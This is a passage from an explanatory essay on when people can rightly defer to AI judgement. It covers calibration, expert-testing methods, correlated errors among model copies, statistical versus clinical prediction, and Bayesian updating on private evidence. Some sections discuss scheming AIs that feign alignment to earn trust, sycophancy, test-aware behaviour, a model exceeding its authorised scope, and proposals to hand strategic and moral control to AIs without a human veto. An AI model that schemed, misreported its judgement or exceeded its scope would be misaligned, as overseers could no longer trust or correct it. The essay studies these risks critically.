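Predictable errors can persist even where there is feedback, since AI forecasting agents are still sometimes overconfident. Suppose that only 80% of the claims an agent rates 90% likely come true. The agent isn't efficient, because its users can predict the error, but it may still forecast much better than they do. They should read its 90% as 80% and defer to the corrected figure. So deference does not require efficiency, but users of an inefficient system need to know where it tends to go wrong.

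A comment beneath the Arbital entry gives a proof that every superintelligence is efficient at everything. If people could predict an error in its estimates, the argument goes, the superintelligence could predict it too, because it is by definition better than people at predicting its own errors. It would then correct any bias it knew about. The proof assumes that the superintelligence has all the evidence people would use to predict the error. It also assumes that the superintelligence is better than people at finding its own mistakes, which is much of what someone deciding whether to defer would want to know.

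Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), wanted a standard for when people could rely on one system to understand everything that another had worked out. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he says that a system epistemically dominates a computation if it is better informed than that computation. A system is universal, roughly, if it dominates every computation simpler than itself.

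Suppose the hospital also runs a small program that estimates the probability of the disease from scans alone. The AI says 90% and the program says 40%. If the AI dominates the program, the doctor should stay at 90% after seeing both figures, because the AI has already taken account of anything the program detected. With C(H) for the program's estimate, this is

P(H | A(H) = x and C(H) = y) = x

Christiano's full definition applies the same requirement to every quantity, and to many kinds of information about the two sets of beliefs beyond the two figures.

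Domination is hardest to achieve when a program works but nobody understands why. A developer might search through many simple programs, keep the one that best predicts the labels on a collection of photographs, and run it on a new photograph. The program's success on the collection is a reason to trust it on the new photograph, even if its rules look strange. A system that dominated the program would therefore have to work out whatever those rules imply about the new photograph.

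Christiano defines domination from the point of view of whoever is judging the two systems. He doesn't require the dominating system to be closer to the truth about everything, because even learning a fact moves some beliefs in the wrong direction. For example, a positive result from a good test will make a doctor more confident of disease even when the patient is healthy. *Towards formalizing universality* notes that, under this definition, a universal system must know every fact that the judge knows. An AI that lacks the sign therefore can't be universal from the doctor's point of view.

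The judge's trust could also be misplaced. If a hostile program devised a plan to trick the AI, domination would mean only that the judge doesn't expect the plan to succeed. Christiano accepts this limitation because he thinks nobody could guarantee more. Domination therefore describes complete trust in an AI, but someone deciding whether to defer would still need to know how an AI could earn that trust.

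### Judging an expert without knowing the answer

Testing an AI by comparing its answers with your own can make it look less accurate than you even when it is more accurate. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of yes-or-no diagnoses, an AI is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (67.5% of cases) or both are wrong (2.5%). If she grades the AI against her own answers, she will give it a score of 70% and conclude that it is slightly worse than she is, while she would give 100% to an AI that copied all her mistakes.

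People who consult human experts have the same problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to believe. A layperson is very unlikely to settle the dispute directly, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* also says, because the experts' training gives them an advantage the layperson can't match. Goldman therefore looks for evidence about the experts themselves: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, assessments and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. *No Trespassing!* is more pessimistic about such evidence and proposes abandoning the problem.

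Some of the evidence Goldman proposes for judging experts is weaker for AI than for people. He suggests that a layperson who can't follow two experts' arguments may still notice which one answers the other's objections. But a language model can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection, whichever side it is defending, so its fluency is little evidence that it is right. Benchmarks and independent evaluations can serve as credentials, but the evaluators also need to know the right answers. An AI has no career to protect, but it may still be biased because its maker is selling a product and its training may have rewarded it for pleasing users.

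Goldman puts most hope in track records. Only experts can assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when she makes it, but anyone can check it on the day by looking up. People can test an AI in the same way by asking it questions that were hard when first asked but that later events settled. A hospital could give it the records of patients whose diagnoses were uncertain until an autopsy, as long as its training data didn't include the autopsy results. Its score would show how well it diagnoses cases that doctors were unsure about, and nobody would have to be as good as the AI to mark its answers.

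### Questions without feedback

Many answers can never be checked the way an eclipse prediction can. Nobody will find out how a war would have gone under a different treaty, and no later event will reveal the answer to a moral question. To justify deferring to an AI on such questions, people have to argue from its success on others.

One reason for doubt is that training without feedback from the world depends on human approval. Suppose someone in 1800 had trained an AI on physicians' ratings of treatment plans. Most physicians approved of bloodletting, so the AI would have learned to recommend it, and a more capable AI would have learned to recommend it more persuasively. Training on whether patients recovered could have taught it that the physicians were wrong. So the same AI could be much better than its teachers at setting bones, where anyone can see the result, but no better at treating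 fevers.

Another reason success on checkable tasks is weak evidence about other tasks is that systems with and without good general judgement may succeed at similar rates. Suppose an AI has passed a long series of tests in mathematics and coding, and its users wonder whether it has good judgement in general or only on the kinds of task it trained on. A system with good general judgement might pass with probability 95%, and a narrow specialist with probability 90%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so passing hardly favours general judgement, however impressive the performance. A test on an unfamiliar type of question would be more informative. If the general system would pass it 80% of the time and the specialist 20%, passing would have a likelihood ratio of 4.

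Some skills probably do carry over. Noticing a contradiction, or an explanation that everyone else has missed, is useful in both mathematics and foreign policy. But a policy adviser also has to judge which considerations matter most, and a mathematics test provides little evidence of that ability. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt considers what tests would have to show before people let AIs manage the risks of AI. He concludes that at least part of the testing must establish that good behaviour generalises to domains people couldn't check, which he thinks is possible but not easy.

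### Agreement among copies

Someone who can't check an AI's answer might ask it again, or ask a thousand copies of it. Agreement among independent judges is strong evidence. Suppose three independent systems each answer about 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If all three say yes, the odds that they are right are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1.

Three copies of one model are not independent, because they share the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots. Suppose that a flaw in training makes every copy wrong on 8% of questions, and that each copy also makes random errors on the other questions, bringing its total error rate to 10%. If three copies agree, the odds that they are right are only about 11 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for a single copy. Adding more copies can remove the random errors, but a majority vote among a thousand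 copies would still be wrong on 8% of questions.

Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong, so each follower has a likelihood ratio of 1. Models from different companies are more independent than copies of one model, but probably not fully independent, since they learn from much of the same text. Disagreement among copies is more useful than agreement, because it shows with little effort that at least some of them are wrong.

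### Whether the answer is the AI's best judgement

An AI with excellent judgment could still misreport its conclusions. In defining universality, Christiano ascribes beliefs to a system based on its answers to questions, and he notes that this would fail for someone who wasn't answering honestly.

The most benign possibility is that the AI isn't fully applying its abilities. Redwood Research asks that a system's abilities be "well elicited", meaning that it applies them to the task about as much as a committed person would. An AI might be able to find the flaw in a plan but stop at the first answer that looks acceptable. Training can also teach it to say what its users want to hear, regardless of what it has worked out about the question.

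In the worst case, the AI is scheming: it pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. Such a system might answer accurately for years to earn people's trust, then mislead them when a lie would gain it the most. If an honest AI and a patient schemer would both pass every test, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart.

Greenblatt lists other ways tests could mislead. An AI may notice that it is being tested and behave differently without intending to deceive anyone. Someone may have tampered with its training data. It may also behave well in testing and then read a malicious message that changes its behaviour.

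Greater capability doesn't remove these problems by itself. Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a new model, more capable than any before it, sometimes exceeds the scope its developers authorised. That wouldn't show that the model answers dishonestly, but a model that exceeds its instructions when it acts may also pursue something other than accuracy when it answers. Its users would therefore need separate evidence that it reports its best judgement. Internal tests may catch some of these failures before release, but they can't show how many they miss.

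Dishonesty is much less of a worry with a system that only outputs the probability of a disease. If hospitals check its figures against later diagnoses, misreporting its best estimate lowers its score like any other error. Honesty becomes a separate problem mainly when an AI can plan, can tell which of its answers people will check, and has something to gain by misreporting the others.

### Handing over strategic and safety decisions

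These difficulties are greatest when people consider letting AIs decide how to develop and manage AI itself. People get little feedback on such decisions, a single bad one might be irreversible, and a scheming AI would have much to gain from them.

Redwood Research uses "deferring" more broadly than philosophers do. Greenblatt uses it to mean that AIs would do virtually all the work of building more capable and aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. People might accept an AI's conclusion about a risk and still decide for themselves how to respond, but under full deference in his sense they would leave both the judgment and the response to the AIs.

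He expects people who insist on doing the work themselves to fall behind competitors, and he thinks full deference is probably the best available strategy if they are in a great hurry and can't gain more time. But he also says that full deference carries huge risks and that gaining time for safety work would be highly preferable.

Greenblatt's conditions for a good handover go well beyond intelligence. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must remain corrigible, meaning that they let some group of people correct and control them. They must faithfully pursue people's interests on huge, open-ended tasks that nobody can check. They must also be good at messy conceptual work, foreseeing safety problems, and making decisions with little or no feedback. Greenblatt suggests that they should match the best human experts in these respects, though he admits that nobody really knows what level is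 enough.

The AIs would also have to stay aligned while doing work that would take people decades. Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting them to match top experts safely over any reasonable period, such as a month, and that extending this to a decade would be easier.

Greenblatt would hand over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed for the job, which is surprising given Bostrom's principle. He expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme and harder for people to oversee. A stronger AI might judge strategy better, but people would have less reason to believe it was telling them what it really thought. On this view, greater capability supports one premise of the argument for deference but weakens the case for another, and beyond some point it weakens the argument overall.

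Extra speed wouldn't change his mind. A more capable system might work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, but in either case people would need at least a few months to make the handover safe, and the AIs' working time would be a small part of the total. The first AIs could also decide later, after much more analysis than people had time for, whether to hand over to a stronger system.

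#### The Basin of Good Deference

Greenblatt doesn't think the first AIs have to be perfect, because they could improve the AIs that come after them. He says AIs are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so while avoiding catastrophe. The idea extends an older one about corrigibility, that a sufficiently corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible.

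A simple model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a slightly flawed AI removes more flaws from its successor than it introduces, so that each generation has 80% as many flaws as the one before. After ten generations, the number of flaws falls to about 11% of the original. A more seriously flawed AI might overlook problems and add new ones, so that each generation has 120% as many flaws as the last. After ten generations, there are about six times as many as at the start. The basin is the set of starting points from which the number of flaws shrinks.

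Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he says it is unclear how it works and how easy it would be to get into. He also thinks staying in it could take a lot of work. The extra work of keeping AIs aligned and wise might be negligible compared with the work of making them more capable, or it might be ten times as great. He estimates a chance of perhaps more than 90% that AIs given a good start would manage the risks with about a month's lead over rivals, but the estimate does not include the chance of getting a good start.

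A critic can object that people would have to train the first AIs on their own judgements about which safety arguments are good. If those people can't tell good arguments from bad ones, the training will produce an AI that is skilled at satisfying them, much like the AI that recommended bloodletting. Having that AI train a better one wouldn't obviously help, since it would have learned what counts as "better" from the same people.

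Defenders can reply that people could train an AI to change its mind the way careful people do when they get new evidence, instead of training it on their current opinions. A system that did this for the equivalent of many years might reach far better conclusions than the ones people hold now. This is a good reply if people can recognise careful reasoning even when they can't recognise a correct conclusion. They often can in science, where experiments have exposed many bad habits of reasoning. It is less clear that they can in strategy or philosophy, where respected experts reason differently and still disagree after decades.

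Greenblatt accepts that experts disagree strongly about AI risk, but guesses that expert-level judgement would be enough. He thinks evidence could settle many of the disagreements and that AIs would have enough labour to pursue several strategies at once. This approach would help with disagreements about testable facts, but less so if most of the AIs were copies with the same blind spot, because they might all neglect the same strategy.

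Another objection is that Greenblatt's essay leaves out much of the problem. He mostly assumes that other work has already ruled out scheming and the other reasons why tests might mislead, though he says that much of the difficulty lies there. His account is therefore best read as describing what people would still have to establish once they had reason to think the AIs were honest. He also worries that AIs able to do all this might already be extremely powerful in some respects, so dangerous things could happen before anyone was ready to hand over.

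Deciding to hand over to AIs doesn't show that people trust them very much. Redwood Research would compare handing over with the alternatives, and Greenblatt warns that if time is short, it may still be extremely risky when it becomes the better option. If people expected a 40% chance of catastrophe after handing over and a 60% chance otherwise, they should hand over, but they would still have no reason to believe everything the AIs told them.

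### Handing over moral decisions

Greenblatt wants people to keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would eventually hand over most of these decisions too. The author, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, much better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to make them during very rapid technological change. The essay also argues that the AIs should reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values in response, because fixing today's values would probably make today's moral errors permanent.

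According to the essay, nearly all past societies accepted practices that now seem appalling, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. People might, for instance, create enormous numbers of conscious digital minds and ignore their suffering. They could ask AIs for moral advice, but Bentham's Bulldog expects them to disregard advice they dislike, just as many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong continue to eat it.

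Before handing most critical decisions to AIs, people should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should be excellent philosophers, hold stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and be unwilling to lock in their current values. They should also be far more intelligent than people and have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. Greenblatt would start with the weakest adequate AIs, while Bentham's Bulldog would wait for "immense cognitive superiority" before turning over most decisions. The two positions are compatible only if the weaker AIs can help people verify the stronger ones.

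Philosophical ability is the hardest condition to check. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans, and designing philosophy benchmarks. But its argument depends on philosophers having failed to agree on the most important moral questions. If they judge an AI by its conclusions, they are like the doctor who marked a better diagnostician at 70%. If they judge it by its arguments, they may reward skill at persuading philosophers. They could more safely test whether it finds errors that other philosophers recognise once someone points them out, though this would show only that it is a good critic, not that it reaches true conclusions.

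Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics seems harder to verify than many other subjects, but thinks there is a decent chance of building AIs that can solve it. The author says people could find out whether an AI had discovered a moral truth or merely come to like a conclusion by asking it, once they were confident of its philosophical ability. They would need to gain that confidence in some way other than asking the AI.

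Bentham's Bulldog compares two theories about the value of populations. Under totalism, a population's value is the total welfare of everyone who exists, while under critical-level theories, an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. If totalism is true, the best world according to a critical-level theory might achieve only about 1% of the possible value. If a critical-level theory is true, the best world according to totalism might be worse than nothing, because it could contain vast numbers of people below the threshold. These stakes are a reason to want the best possible judge, but also to fear an AI that confidently adopts the wrong theory.

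The essay's guess is that a world without any guiding moral aim would have less than 1% of the value of the best world. Suppose, to simplify, that the best world is worth 100, that handing over either produces it or fails, and that not handing over produces a world worth 1. If failure is worth 0, handing over is the better bet whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If failure could be as bad as success is good, worth −100, the chance has to be above about 50%. So the case for handing over depends heavily on how bad a failed handover could be, and therefore on how well people can check the AIs first.

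Critics also object that even an AI with excellent moral judgement might have no right to govern. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already hand power to elected representatives, and that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more digital minds than there are people. Humans could also keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. The comparison with representatives is limited, because voters can remove a representative who serves them badly. The essay proposes a legal way for people to take back control if they hand it over early, but that would work only if the AIs still respected it when they disagreed. The essay adds that morally superior AIs would know if disenfranchising people were wrong, but this can't reassure someone who doubts that the AIs would be morally superior.

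To guard against a company or government building AIs that serve its own interests, Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan. This would make it harder for one developer to impose its values. It would help less with mistakes that all the models had learned from similar data, or with moral errors shared by the people who trained them.

The essay also considers letting people keep a veto. It compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players in history, which would only make him play worse. Chess is a favourable example because decades of results show that Carlsen is better. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI that makes moral or strategic decisions. Carlsen and the beginner also see the same board, whereas a person with a veto over an AI may know something relevant that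 the AI does not.

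## What counts as private evidence and how to recognise it

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' judgement with predictions from statistical formulas, gave the standard example of a person knowing something that a prediction leaves out. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg, you can be confident that he will stay at home, however good the formula's record is. According to the biographical article *Paul Meehl*, the broken leg justifies an exception to the formula because people can establish it very accurately and it is strongly correlated with staying in.

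Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have contrary evidence as clear as a broken leg, so they should rarely if ever set aside a valid formula. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives extracts from the studies behind this warning. In one, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 new university students from their school rank and a single aptitude score. Counsellors also had several more test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, but they did no better than the clerk. In another study, of 543 students, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, although this result was only borderline significant.

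The counsellors must have learned many things that the formulas left out. But few facts about a student predict grades as strongly as a broken leg predicts a night at home, and the counsellors apparently couldn't tell which facts did.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a trick that Dawes played on his colleagues at the University of Oregon. He told the psychology admissions committee that it would see only applicants whose grades and test scores passed a cut-off, but he secretly included some below it who he thought had particular strengths that their scores didn't reflect. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. Each one's special strength was matched by a comparable strength in an applicant who had passed the cut-off. The trick shows how a fact can look exceptional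 until someone checks how common it is, though it doesn't show how the rejected applicants would have performed.

Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which a critical care specialist who had examined the patients made better predictions than a scoring system, perhaps because the examination revealed signs that were not in the system's data. A later version of the system outperformed this kind of judgement. Evidence that is private because one model lacks it may therefore be available to the next.

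### Kinds of private evidence

The simplest kind of private evidence is an observation that nobody has recorded, like the sign in the hospital case. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A patient who has had little contact with hospitals may have no record of taking them, but an emergency doctor can ask.

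People also know things they can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. A nurse may see that a patient is getting worse without being able to say what has changed. Such skill may lie more in perceiving than in judging. Dawes and colleagues describe pathologists who saw useful information in biopsy slides but combined it badly. The slides came from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. The pathologists' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of nine separate features predicted survival modestly well.

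Some facts are useful only in one place and for a short time. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never collect all the facts of this kind that an economy uses. One of his examples was a shipper who knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. A shop manager who knows the council will close the road outside tomorrow has the same advantage over an AI that forecasts sales from past receipts.

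Other facts are confidential. If an AI gives a 3% chance that a company's chief executive will leave by June, an assistant who has seen her signed contract with a rival knows that the estimate is too low, but may not be allowed to tell the AI about the contract.

People also know what they want. An AI might advise a pianist with an injured hand to have the operation that most reliably stops the pain, when she cares more about keeping her fingers mobile. Her private evidence is about how much she values each outcome rather than how likely it is.

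Finally, a person may know something about how the AI reached its answer. If the doctor discovers that the scan in the file belongs to another patient with the same name, she loses her reason to trust the 90%, much as the man looking at widgets lost his reason to trust his eyes when he heard about the red light. But she learns nothing about whether her own patient has the disease, so she has no basis for adjusting the 90% up or down. She should run the system again with the right scan or, if she can't, rely on her other evidence.

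A fact can be private evidence even if it is in a patient's file. If the software couldn't read a handwritten letter in the file, a doctor who has read it still has evidence the AI lacks.

### Facts the AI has already inferred

Conversely, an AI may have taken most of a fact into account without ever receiving it. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) found an example in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, when they built a model to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa. A house's type of heating predicts its price well on its own, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.80%, compared with 6.23% for a rating of the house's materials and finish. The model had already captured most of the information in heating type through other features correlated with it.

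Someone who lowers a house's valuation because of its heating, when the model has in effect already done so, counts the same evidence twice. A doctor could make the same mistake. Suppose a doctor smells smoke on a patient's clothes, and 60% of people with a certain lung disease smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. The smell seems to have a likelihood ratio of about 3. But if the patient's record shows prescriptions for nicotine patches and blood results typical of a smoker, nearly everyone with a similar record smokes, whether or not they have the disease. Among those patients the ratio is close to 1, so the smell should barely change the AI's estimate.

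Holstein and colleagues point out that double counting is hard to guard against, because when no dataset includes a fact, nobody can calculate how much of it the model has already inferred. They saw no double counting in their experiment, but most of the practice houses had the same heating, which made it easy for participants to learn that heating didn't matter much.

### Different readings of the same evidence

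A doctor who reads the same scan as the AI and judges a shadow harmless has a second opinion about shared evidence, not a fact that the AI lacks. Such opinions have a poor record. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout call it a golden rule that, on problems of social prediction, statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts who have the same evidence, and usually more so.

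Dawes and colleagues explain part of the reason. Researchers have split experts' judgements into a part that a simple weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder that presumably reflects intuition. Only the first part correlates with outcomes. If the remainder contained real insight, it should have correlated with them too.

The golden rule covers social prediction, such as who will do well at university or commit another crime, so it may not hold for reading scans. A doctor who reads a scan differently from the AI should therefore give her reading whatever weight the record of such readings supports, and not treat it as if she had found a broken leg.

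### The feeling of being right

Sometimes a person feels certain that the AI is wrong but has no new fact and can't point to anything it has misread. Philosophers who study disagreement have debated whether such a conviction is evidence. Peter van Inwagen holds that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis held that the two are compatible. Lewis understood all of van Inwagen's arguments, so van Inwagen suggested that he himself might have some insight that Lewis lacked and that he couldn't communicate.

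This is possible, since people recognise voices and faces without being able to explain how, and are usually right. If van Inwagen had seen something Lewis missed, they had different evidence, and van Inwagen could reasonably keep his view.

Richard Feldman objected that Lewis could say the same. Lewis presumably found his own position just as compelling, which gave van Inwagen evidence that Lewis had an apparent insight too. Without an independent reason to think his own insight was the genuine one, van Inwagen had no more right to rely on it than Lewis had to rely on his. Van Inwagen experienced his own insight and only heard about Lewis's, but the reverse was true for Lewis, so a defence based on this difference would let both remain confident when at least one was wrong.

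Feldman's objection doesn't apply neatly to an AI, which may have no feeling of insight to set against the doctor's. But the AI has a track record, which is a better reason to trust it than a feeling would be. Unlike the philosophers, the doctor can eventually find out how often her convictions are right. Suppose that, among patients to whom the AI gives a 90% chance of disease, she feels sure the disease is absent in 30% of those without it and 20% of those with it. Her conviction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds, which lowers the odds of disease from 9 to 1 to 6 to 1. So even when she feels sure that such a patient is healthy, her credence in the disease should be about 86%.

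### Testing for information beyond the model

Researchers can use data to find out whether experts as a group know something that a model doesn't. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because experts can have extra information and still use the rest of their evidence so badly that they are less accurate than the model. Alur and colleagues therefore look at cases that the model can't tell apart.

1. Find pairs of past patients for whom all of the model's inputs were the same, or as close to the same as possible.
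2. Count how many of the doctors' decisions about these patients turned out to be wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the one the doctors made about the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. See how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the doctors were probably using information that the inputs don't contain.

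If X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and D for the doctor's decision, the hypothesis under test is

P(Y | X and D) = P(Y | X)

In other words, once you know the inputs, learning what the doctor decided tells you nothing more about the outcome.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, meaning that the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

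The doctors did worse than the score on simple accuracy. Their decisions were correct for 55% of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 was correct for 60%. The doctors were very cautious, admitting 86% of patients when only about 42% had a bad outcome.

The test nonetheless found that the doctors knew something the inputs didn't capture. It used 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and just one of the two had a bad outcome, so swapping the decisions changed the number of errors. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs, when luck alone would have given about 22. Fewer than one in 1,000 random shuffles of the decisions did as well.

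Since the patients in each pair had the same nine inputs, a better reading of those inputs can't explain the result, so the doctors must have had other information. That information was private only in relation to the score, and an AI that read the whole record might have had much of it. The test is also hard to apply to such an AI because no two patients have identical scans and notes, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend easily to such complex inputs. The test also doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, as admitting a patient might.

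#### Cases that look the same to every model

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, drop the requirement of matching inputs. They choose a set of models and look for groups of cases within which none of the models can predict much. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the set,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Cov is covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. If human predictions still vary with the outcome within such a group, they add information that none of the models can supply. An algorithm can then use human judgement in the groups where it helps and ignore it elsewhere.

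They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models to detect a fully or partly collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models. But all eight models reported a collapse in the same 148 X-rays (29.6%), so their results couldn't distinguish the patients who had one from those who didn't. Within that group, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without a collapse and detected 84.0% of those with one.

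The radiologists had seen only the X-rays, so they had no private facts. They read the shared evidence differently, and in this group they read it better than any of the models did. This is an exception to the idea that human readings add nothing, though perhaps a smaller one than it appears. The answers counted as correct came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so part of the advantage may reflect habits that radiologists share.

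In another of their experiments, people probably did have extra facts. Participants looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. They could see the whole photograph, while an algorithm used only 33 features of it, such as the number of people. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best set of participants. Yet the participants' guesses helped to predict success among photographs that the algorithm rated alike.

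#### What the extra information is worth

Neither test shows whether the extra information would improve anyone's decisions. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure this with an imaginary decision-maker who uses information perfectly. Let R(V) be the average payoff this decision-maker would get from seeing V. The value of human judgements beyond an AI's predictions is then

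R(AI predictions and human judgements) − R(AI predictions)

The same subtraction works for a single fact. In the earlier example, 1,000 patients each had a 90% probability of disease, and 45 of the 95 who showed the sign were ill. If a missed case does 1 unit of harm and a needless treatment does 1.5, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 60%. Without knowing who has the sign, the best policy is to treat everyone, which leads to 100 needless treatments and 150 units of harm. With that knowledge, the best policy is to treat everyone except those 95, which misses 45 cases and leaves 50 needless treatments, for a total of 120 units. The sign is therefore worth 30 units per 1,000 patients. If a missed case were four times as bad as a needless treatment, the sign would be worth nothing, because treating everyone would be best with or without it.

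A value near zero can mean that a fact is irrelevant to the decision or that the AI has already used it. It can also be misleading, because some facts are useful only in combination. For example, a drug might protect people with a certain gene variant and harm everyone else equally. If half of patients have the variant, knowing only that a patient took the drug doesn't help predict how she will do. But if the AI knows whether she has the variant, it can predict the drug's effect once the doctor tells it that she took the drug. Guo and colleagues address this by averaging a fact's contribution over every combination with the other facts they measured, but this can't account for facts that nobody measured.

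In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the measure to particular values of a fact, such as a temperature of 21°C. They also compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with five AI models, and found that the reports and each model had useful information the other lacked. The correct answers came from blood tests, so agreement among radiologists can't explain the result.

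People who have both useful information and an AI's prediction may not combine them well. Guo and colleagues analysed an experiment on detecting faked videos and found that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the information they measured, while unaided people's judgements contained about 15%. People who saw the AI's predictions reached only about 30%, though they could have done much better by copying the AI.

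### Telling people what the model lacks

One possible remedy is to tell people which facts the model doesn't have, a form of feature transparency. Workers who screen calls to child-abuse hotlines have told researchers they are unsure what information their AI tool has. Holstein and colleagues tested the remedy with their house-price model, from which they had withheld three facts: the heating, the number of full bathrooms, and the rating of materials and finish. Each of 664 participants saw all eight facts about a house, along with the model's prediction, and estimated the price. They practised on 12 houses with feedback and then estimated 12 more without it. Some participants received no notice about the missing facts, some received one at the start, and the rest received both the notice and a reminder beside every house.

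The constant reminders changed how people made their estimates. Participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online tended to disregard the model when they had no reminders. With reminders, their estimates looked much more like the model's figure corrected for the missing facts. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish.

But neither kind of notice made estimates significantly more accurate. Among less experienced participants, the single notice at the start even increased errors, possibly because it made them trust the model less without helping them correct it. Participants in every group, including those who received no notice, beat the model, by about $17,800 per house on average. With only eight facts to consider and feedback during practice, they could work out which facts the model did not take into account. Holstein and colleagues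 think reminders might help more in places like the hotlines, where workers have hundreds of facts to consider and get no immediate feedback.

### Questions to ask about a single case

A doctor with one patient in front of her can't run a statistical test, but she can examine her evidence in a similar way. She can answer some questions without knowing anything about the AI's inputs:

- What exactly have I noticed, and could a colleague confirm it? A colleague can look for the sign, but can't check a feeling.
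- How often would I see this in patients who have the disease, and how often in patients who don't?
- Would I find something just as striking if I looked as hard at patients for whom I accept the AI's answer? The Oregon committee's applicants failed this check.
- When I have disagreed with the AI for this kind of reason before, how often was I right?

Other questions require her to know what the AI received:

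- Did it have this fact, in a form it could use?
- Could it have inferred the fact from something else it had?
- Were its inputs correct, and did they belong to this patient?

She may be able to tell from a list of inputs whether the AI had the fact, but to find out whether the inputs were correct, she has to compare them with the patient. She can't tell from the list whether the AI inferred the fact, as in the heating example, where heating wasn't on the model's list. If the hospital has recorded the sign in enough past patients, it can look at the patients the AI gave about a 90% chance of having the disease and check whether those with the sign had it less often than those without. If both groups had the disease equally often, the sign adds nothing to the AI's figure, even if the AI was never told about it.

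## How much private evidence should change the answer

Once the doctor is confident that the AI never received the sign, she can use Bayes' rule to combine the AI's odds with the strength of the sign into a new probability. But that strength depends on what evidence the AI has already used, so she can't simply look it up in a textbook.

### The updating rule

Let H be the claim that the patient has the disease, R the record that the AI read, and E the sign. Among patients with this record, the share who have both the disease and the sign is

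P(H and E | R) = P(H | R) × P(E | H and R)

and the share who have the sign without the disease is

P(not-H and E | R) = P(not-H | R) × P(E | not-H and R)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds of disease for a patient with both this record and this sign. On the right-hand side, the first terms divide to give the odds of disease on the record alone, and the second terms divide to give a likelihood ratio. If the AI has judged the record well, its odds can stand in for the odds on the record alone, so

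new odds = AI's odds × likelihood ratio of the private evidence, given what the AI already used

Under Elga's rule, the doctor should adopt the credence the AI would have if it knew about the sign. When she can't ask the AI, she can use this formula to work out that credence. She takes the AI's assessment of the record from the screen and supplies only the likelihood ratio for the sign, so she needs to understand only the sign rather than the whole case.

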